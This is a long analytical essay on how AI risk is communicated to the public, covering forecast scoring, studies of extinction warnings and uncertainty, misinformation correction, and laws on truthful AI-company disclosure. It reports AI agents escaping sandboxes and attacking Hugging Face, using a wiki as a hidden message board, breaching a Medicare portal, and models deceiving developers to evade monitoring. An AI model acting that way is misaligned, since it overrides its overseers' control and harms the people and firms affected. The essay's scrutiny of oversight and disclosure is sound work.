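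The named test avoids an argument about what superintelligence means, though it covers much less than the word does. The date prevents the speaker from saying "not yet" forever. Without the 30%, listeners would probably hear a confident prediction, when the speaker thinks the event is less likely than not. The reasons let someone who knows the test well object that the remaining projects are no harder than the others. The promise to report back matters because people tend to announce their correct forecasts and forget the rest. Once a speaker has twenty such forecasts on record, listeners can judge the speaker by those as well as by job title.

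A speaker who gives a probability of extinction would have to admit that the number can't be scored, and name the nearer events that would raise or lower it. Saying "between 1% and 20%" may be more honest than "10%" if the speaker couldn't defend 10% against 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even on the question of a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts on the 2025 panel gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. That question had a clear definition and a date, and the answer came within a year.

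A forecast may also not come true because people acted on it. Williams's estimate was for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so it would no longer apply if governments responded to the warning with either one. If nobody then died, critics would say the warning was wrong, but that outcome wouldn't refute it. Forecasters have to state such conditions at the start, since anyone can add one after the date has passed.

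## What warnings, uncertainty and corrections do to audiences

A forecast can leave listeners worse informed even if it gives a date, a probability and good reasons. Critics of extinction warnings fear that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Speakers fear that audiences will trust them less if they admit how little they know. Many people also assume that a good explanation will correct a false belief about superintelligence. Researchers have tested these assumptions on ordinary audiences, though mostly with topics other than AI.

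### Extinction and everyday harm

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk draws concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.

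Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the news items would differ in subject but not in tone. Some participants read five items about AI threatening humanity. Others read five about present harms, such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the average effect of the items about AI threatening humanity.

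| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk distracts people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one of the six is. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to make three or four results look significant, so they also applied a stricter standard. Both figures in the first row meet that standard, as does the 0.18 in the second. The one negative figure, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly misses it, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce the fall. June's margin of error works out at about 0.3 points either way. Averaging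 the May and June results gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so extinction headlines may distract readers, but probably not by much.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is hard to explain if they were imagining human extinction. The only sign of distraction therefore comes from these impact ratings, which many participants may not have taken literally.

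Reading five headlines isn't much like living through months of alarming news, and the participants were all volunteers from one survey website. They could also rate themselves very worried about everything, whereas voters have to choose. But when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose, extinction came last.

Americans saw far more than five headlines in the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after Coxon resigned, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53%, little changed since March, expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control,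 and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Worry about jobs had already been growing. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier.

People seem able to hold both worries at once. But the polls are weaker evidence than the experiments because they have no control group. Worry about everyday harm might have risen faster if Coxon had kept quiet.

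Polls that ask different questions can also seem to show a surge in fear that didn't happen. Quinnipiac's 73% is nearly triple the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll four months earlier, but people who think extinction unlikely can still be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes a fairer comparison. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. Wording changed the percentages a good deal, but negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five.

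Critics who complain of distraction are also talking about newspaper space, research money and lawmakers' time, which survey experiments don't measure. O'Sullivan points out that Britain set up its AI taskforce to deal mainly with extreme, hypothetical risks, and that even the European Union's AI Act, which does regulate present harms, has a section on future ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle whether institutions' priorities are affected.

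*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks critics to prove each step of their case. If they think extinction talk brought in investment, for example, they would have to rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both. They would also have to show that the extra investment reduced attention to present harms.

Even a count of news stories could support either side of the dispute over whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from other AI issues. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 10 of them about extinction, and 200 the next year, 80 of them about extinction. The other stories have fallen from 90% of the coverage to 60%, but their number has risen from 90 to 120. A critic of the warnings can cite the share and a defender can cite the number, but neither knows how many other stories the newspaper would have run without the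 interest in extinction. Lawmakers' time is harder to expand. If a committee has 20 days for hearings, a day on rogue agents takes a day from another subject, though that subject may be farm subsidies rather than chatbots.

### Saying how uncertain a number is

Speakers who leave out their doubts often believe that the public dislikes uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this belief in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

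In the first experiment, participants read an official figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

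The other experiments had mostly similar results. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online ones, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and trust in its source by 0.03, which is practically nothing. The vague sentence lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. The experiment on the BBC site involved 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a study of 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also found that a range slightly lowered trust in Covid-19 statistics but not in their source.

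A small loss of trust in the number is hardly a problem, since people should rely a little less on a number that might be wrong. Losing trust in the speaker would matter more, but giving a range did not reduce trust in the speaker.

The range indicated how far off the figure might be and the sentence didn't, so comparing them doesn't show that digits are better than words. A sentence such as "the true figure is very unlikely to be more than 5% away" might do as well as the range, but van der Bles and colleagues didn't test one like that.

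Two of their smaller findings are useful to anyone giving a probability of extinction. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make people think a number was any less certain, so saying "an estimated 10% chance" doesn't in practice convey uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, so a speaker who gives a range of 1% to 20% should add that it is very wide.

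All these experiments used official figures about the past or present. An extinction estimate is one person's judgement about the future, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. Older research on health risks was also less reassuring. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of people, but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

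Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on claims about AI, but one of the British results is encouraging. Participants in the third experiment read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Although the top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, including it didn't noticeably reduce trust. METR's finding about Anthropic would make a good test for AI. Researchers could tell one group that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, and another that the factor is probably about 2 but could be 1.3 or 3. If the second group trusted METR just as much, evaluators and journalists would have one less reason to leave out the range.

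### Doubt as a political tool

Uncertainty is also useful to people who want governments to do nothing. In 2018 Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published two papers on how false or misleading ideas about superintelligence might spread. According to the institute's summary of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, one of them considers whether people might deliberately encourage doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect research funding.

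Baum drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, as Casper and colleagues later did. Cigarette companies only needed to keep the safety of smoking in doubt, not prove it, because governments usually wait to act when they think the science is unsettled.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of a campaign to spread doubt about the risks of AI. A survey had identified 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks. But Baum thought such a campaign could work unusually well. The people who know most about AI are often the people building it, as if tobacco growers did most of the research on cancer. Many computer scientists already had sincere doubts, because earlier booms in AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, so a company could quote them. It is also very hard to show by experiment that a machine nobody has built would be dangerous.

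Baum called scepticism political when the speaker wants something other than a better understanding of the subject. By that definition, alarm can be political too. Baum noted that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise the good they do for the environment. Critics of criti-hype suspect the companies of doing something similar now.

The definition depends on motives, which outsiders rarely know, so it may be more practical to watch what doubters do about the missing evidence. A company that says nobody knows whether its models are dangerous, and lets inspectors in, is behaving as though it wants to find out. If it lobbies against inspections instead, the public has grounds for suspicion, though the company may have reasons other than avoiding the answer, such as cost.

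### Correcting a false belief

Baum's other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), argues that it is much better to prevent false beliefs than to correct them, because a correction doesn't erase what people first heard. In a well-known type of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire and then learn that there were no such chemicals. They can repeat the correction but still mention the chemicals when they explain the fire. Similarly, someone who first heard that OpenAI's models had got beyond human control could learn that OpenAI was able to shut them down and still describe the break-in as a loss of control.

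To prevent such beliefs, Baum suggested teaching prominent people about superintelligence, as climate scientists have done with television weather presenters. Journalists could cover open questions, such as what governments should do, instead of staging debates about settled facts. Critics could also damage the reputations of speakers who spread falsehoods. Baum cites an experiment in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent some American state legislators letters about the damage that fact-checkers could do to them. Those legislators were less likely to make false statements than the ones who got no letter.

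Baum expected legal action to help less. The American government sued Philip Morris and other tobacco companies in 1999, and an appeals court didn't uphold the ruling until 2009. In a case that long, a claim about what AI can't do may become false well before the end.

Baum advised countering false beliefs that have already spread by explaining in detail what is wrong with them and what is true instead. The explanation may work better if it also affirms people's self-worth, since the idea of a machine that outdoes them at everything threatens it. Baum also recommended publicizing any agreement among experts and warning people about misinformation before they encounter it.

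In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a political claim made some people believe it more firmly. Later research suggests that corrections are safer than many people feared. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. People may forget a correction, or accept it and still vote as before, but speakers have little reason to withhold one for fear of strengthening the false belief.

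Advance warnings seem less effective than Baum hoped, at least when they are general. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them beforehand that AI-generated text can be unreliable lowered their general trust in such text, but didn't clearly reduce the article's influence. Explaining afterwards what was wrong with the article did reduce its influence, but only the warning and explanation together eliminated it. The article was written by AI but wasn't about AI, so the result may not apply to claims about AI. Still, "beware of AI hype" is a similarly general warning that doesn't identify which claims are false.

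Messages about expert agreement have a modest effect. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, all subjects on which scientists do agree. Telling people about that agreement raised their estimate of it by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the facts by only 0.12.

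### Who decides what is false

There is much less agreement about superintelligence to publicize. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was ruling such a risk out as impossible. Another replied that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The second expert might think that a campaign to correct the misconception named by the first would mislead the public.

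Baum recognizes the difficulty but defines misinformation very broadly, including claims that later turn out to be false. Superintelligence will either be built or not, so by this definition somebody is spreading misinformation about it today. That may be true, but it doesn't help an editor decide now whose article to correct.

Only part of Baum's main example of a clear falsehood is clearly false. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, because it would be "commercially dubious" and the concept was "barely coherent". Baum calls everything after "as far as I know" clearly false. There were dozens of such projects, so the claim that there were none was false. "Commercially dubious" was a forecast, and it has held up poorly. But whether the concept is coherent is a philosophical question. Baum points out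 that it has a research journal and a professional society, but astrology has journals too, so this shows only that people study the concept.

Baum also suggests spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Saying that Pinker was wrong about the projects would be fairer and more useful to readers. Calling him unenlightened invites people to ignore the rest of his argument without reading it.

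Using expert opinion to decide which forecasts are false would be worse. The 2025 expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. A social media company that relied on that forecast could easily have put a warning label on a post that correctly predicted AI would solve one in 2026.

Fact-checkers can more confidently judge claims that can be checked now, such as the announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. When a true claim is repeated without its range or conditions, they can restore them. For forecasts, they can report the reasons and the spread of other estimates. "Researchers disagree widely, and the typical answer in one large survey was 5%" is accurate, though less stirring than a message of consensus.

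### Where the exaggeration gets in

Much of the exaggeration that scientists tend to blame on journalists already appears in press releases. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the research did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The comparison can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, but it makes press offices a sensible place to start looking for the source.

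Hoes and Gilardi's study is a mild example of overstatement. They write in the article that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, but claim in the title that extinction narratives "do not distract". The University of Zurich announced that awareness of present threats "persists even when people are confronted with apocalyptic warnings", though it also quoted Hoes's more careful remark that attention to long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. None of these statements is badly wrong, but a reporter who relied on the title would not learn about the awkward result from May.

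Much news about AI begins with a company's announcement, and there may be no published research to compare it with. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied 760 articles about AI in British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or other initiatives, and journalists used almost twice as many sources from industry as from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed.

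Audiences can also form an exaggerated impression of a claim that nobody exaggerated. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the main disagreements they found was over whether AI is an ordinary tool or something more like a mind. They weren't studying exaggeration, but this disagreement helps explain how audiences can form such impressions. A reader who thinks of AI as a tool may take "The agents got out of the test" to mean a security flaw, while one who thinks of it as a mind may take it to mean a deliberate escape.

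Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases received more coverage. This weakens a possible objection from press officers, that careful announcements get ignored.

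## Whether AI companies can be made to speak truthfully

Claims about an unreleased AI model are much harder to check than a university's press release, because a reporter can read the research behind the press release, but only the developer's staff have used the model, seen it misbehave or measured how much it speeds up their work. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done, but they can wait a long time for it. By May 2026 OpenAI's agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known this for months before the public did. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but Australia's government didn't hear about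 it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate, sometimes about the same fact. Suppose AI has roughly doubled the speed of a company's research. That will impress investors and recruits, so the people who talk to them may round 1.7 up to 2. But a doubling might also trigger the company's own safety rules, interest a regulator and encourage competitors to catch up, so the people who write the safety report may prefer a method that gives 1.9. Neither group has to lie, because the company has many defensible numbers to choose from. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

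Much of what AI companies tell the public is too vague to prove false. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that their claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. A law against false statements can't do much about vague ones, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously.

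### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53 is the law aimed most directly at this problem. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. It also forbids developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

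The word "misleading" is important because it covers true sentences that give a false impression. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and it has to meet both conditions. Suppose an executive announces that the company's models can't get out of their test environment, and then one does. If engineers had tested the environment thoroughly and found no way out, the executive was wrong but broke no law. If engineers had been reporting escapes for weeks and the executive had never asked them, sincerity wouldn't be enough, because the belief wasn't reasonable. If the executive had read the reports, the statement wouldn't have been made in good faith either.

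The rule is narrower than it seems. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Altman's remark about the singularity, promises to cure disease, and forecasts about jobs all fall outside this definition.

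Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Developers with revenue below $500 million also have to obey the main rule, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement that companies publish their risk assessments of models used only internally. Trade groups including TechNet had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

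The change to internal assessments matters most for unreleased models. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the public has no right to see them. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A company may therefore never report an agent that escapes and breaks into a website.

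### Customers and investors

Older laws apply to AI companies as well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company intended to mislead.

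In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena can get documents that a journalist can't, but it isn't evidence of deception, and the FTC hasn't accused either company of that.

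The FTC's powers work better against some falsehoods than others. A customer who chose a chatbot because the company falsely promised to keep conversations private has an obvious complaint. It is less clear that anyone chooses a chatbot because of what its maker said about an unreleased model, though a business might avoid a supplier whose AI agents attack other companies.

Investors get stronger protection. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the S-1 misstates something important to investors, or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts have also held that companies can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

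Those rules penalize companies for leaving bad news out of an S-1, so companies tend to list every danger their lawyers can think of, and readers struggle to tell which ones worry the company. The duty also covers only what matters to investors. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars settles for $5 million after its AI agent steals another firm's data, its shareholders may reasonably not care, but everyone else who keeps data online would want to know.

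### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The following claims are his allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how it tests models. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used sandboxes (sealed test environments) strong enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were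 too weak. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

A court could test some of these assurances more easily than others. If a company promises constant oversight, a court should be able to check its records to see whether anyone was watching. A word like "robust" is closer to advertising, and courts often regard such words as too vague to deceive anyone. Much will therefore depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases.

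Bonta relied on two older laws and didn't list SB 53 in the complaint's caption, perhaps because its definitions are narrow. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. The other law lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on dishonesty, so OpenAI could have to change how it tests its models even if everything it said was true.

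Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI's foundation and its business arm to each pay $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost the two defendants a combined $400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted as one violation, the combined penalty would be $5 billion.

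Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI lied. Its public list was false if OpenAI presented it as all the incidents it knew of, but merely incomplete if it presented the 27 as examples. The severity of the other fifty or so also matters. If they were brief and harmless, people who read the public list had a fair idea of how serious the incidents could be and were wrong only about how common they were. If some were as bad as July's, readers were wrong about the seriousness too.

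Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, because the company, according to Bonta, refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, his office served a subpoena on 30 September, and within seven weeks the public had a number that OpenAI hadn't volunteered.

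A smaller discrepancy shows how easily a true statement about such an incident can mislead. OpenAI said the July attack didn't affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement would probably have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable,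 and the later reports may persuade a judge to order less. But neither addresses the charge of deception, because what OpenAI published after the attack doesn't change whether its earlier assurances were true.

Florida made such a charge before California did. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Altman of concealing ChatGPT's dangers from users, including children, and of suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida's case is about a product that anyone can try, but Californians would have needed a subpoena to find out how often OpenAI's test agents escaped.

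### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report made the misleading statement that AI had sped up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Probably none of these laws would have penalised that statement, because the company's private estimate was just under two and it could easily have argued that it acted in good faith. METR read the private version and published its objection, which is the only reason the public learned that the statement understated the acceleration.

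METR had disagreed with Anthropic about these reports before. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and said it expected the company to revise the public version to match. Outside review can correct a company's document without a court case if the company is willing.

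Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of the acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

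That reason is plausible. Details of how AI speeds up research could be an information hazard, and a company whose chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down shouldn't publish details that would help competitors speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the hidden material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

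The redactions did less harm than they might have because METR could still publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't change them by hiding the evidence for them. Readers did lose the chance to find mistakes in METR's reasoning. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

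Cotra's essay explains that this loss matters because outside scientists, who will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If METR publishes its evidence, scientists who don't profit from faster progress can interpret it, competing companies can learn from one another's safety practices, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. The last benefit is the hardest to get any other way, since a company has little reason to avoid choosing a friendly evaluator if no one can tell which evaluators are good. Other people's opinions would have been especially useful here because much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation.

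Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the S-1 it filed for investors on 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen its redacted parts, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

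On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The order of events shows why it was risky to write "may imminently" in a filing for investors if people could argue that the event had already happened. It doesn't prove that METR's report prompted the amendment.

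The August sentence also left out what progress Anthropic expected. "Not yet by a factor of 2" described only the present, but the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A company at 1.5 today could therefore already meet the threshold if it expected to reach 2 with its next model.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff lasting access, much like an employee's, as embedded evaluators. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, says the arrangement raises questions about independence. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people from METR can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work. Anthropic can't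 veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Older arrangements gave METR less. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's collection of METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Anthropic set stricter terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The three reviewers started work before the October announcement and saw only the internal version of the August report.

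| METR's work | What METR could see | What a company could block | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Internal models and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR said so |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report only | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
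| Assessment of acceleration, November | Private report, staff interviews and internal data | Non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have suppressed entirely, but removed a great deal from the assessment based on much deeper access. An evaluator who spends eleven weeks with the company's data learns many more secrets than one who reads a single report, so better access will often lead to more redaction. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is.

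The most valuable right for an evaluator in this position may be to say what is missing. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. Unlike readers of an ordinary company report, who don't know whether there is a large gap in the evidence, readers of the November assessment know that there is one.

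People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to see things the same way, or soften a criticism to stay welcome. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Its public disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that its judgement has stayed independent so far. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there, whereas bank examiners, some of whom also work inside the institutions they check, have a legal right to be there.

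A voluntary system also puts companies that allow outside evaluation at a disadvantage. Anthropic drew headlines about how much it had redacted because it gave METR access. A developer that gives outside evaluators no access avoids that embarrassment. SB 53 does little to correct this, because it requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but doesn't require them to involve any.

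### People who leave, and people who stay

Employees also know what a company's public statements leave out, but OpenAI once made it very expensive for them to speak up. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from acknowledging that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who refused to sign.

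Such agreements distort the evidence because researchers who stay silent appear content. If ten of twenty departing researchers are alarmed and nine of those ten sign, the public hears from one critic, just as it would if only one of the twenty had been alarmed.

After Piper's article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Two years later, Anthropic staff such as Hubinger and Marks could keep their jobs while saying publicly that their own industry's work might kill everyone.

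SB 53 now puts some of this protection into law. The protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

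SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report to journalists or the public. It probably wouldn't have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and published his warning on X, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside SB 53's coverage who report lawbreaking to the authorities. The legislature removed protection for contractors before passing SB 53. The law might well allow a contract that forbids public criticism but permits reports to the authorities. Regulators would then be better informed than they were in 2024, but the public would still depend on companies choosing not to bring such agreements back.

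### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of SB 53's rule on false statements worry that it will make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since a company that never mentions the risk can't mislead anyone about it. They are especially worried about interviews and blog posts, where nothing obliges companies to raise the subject.

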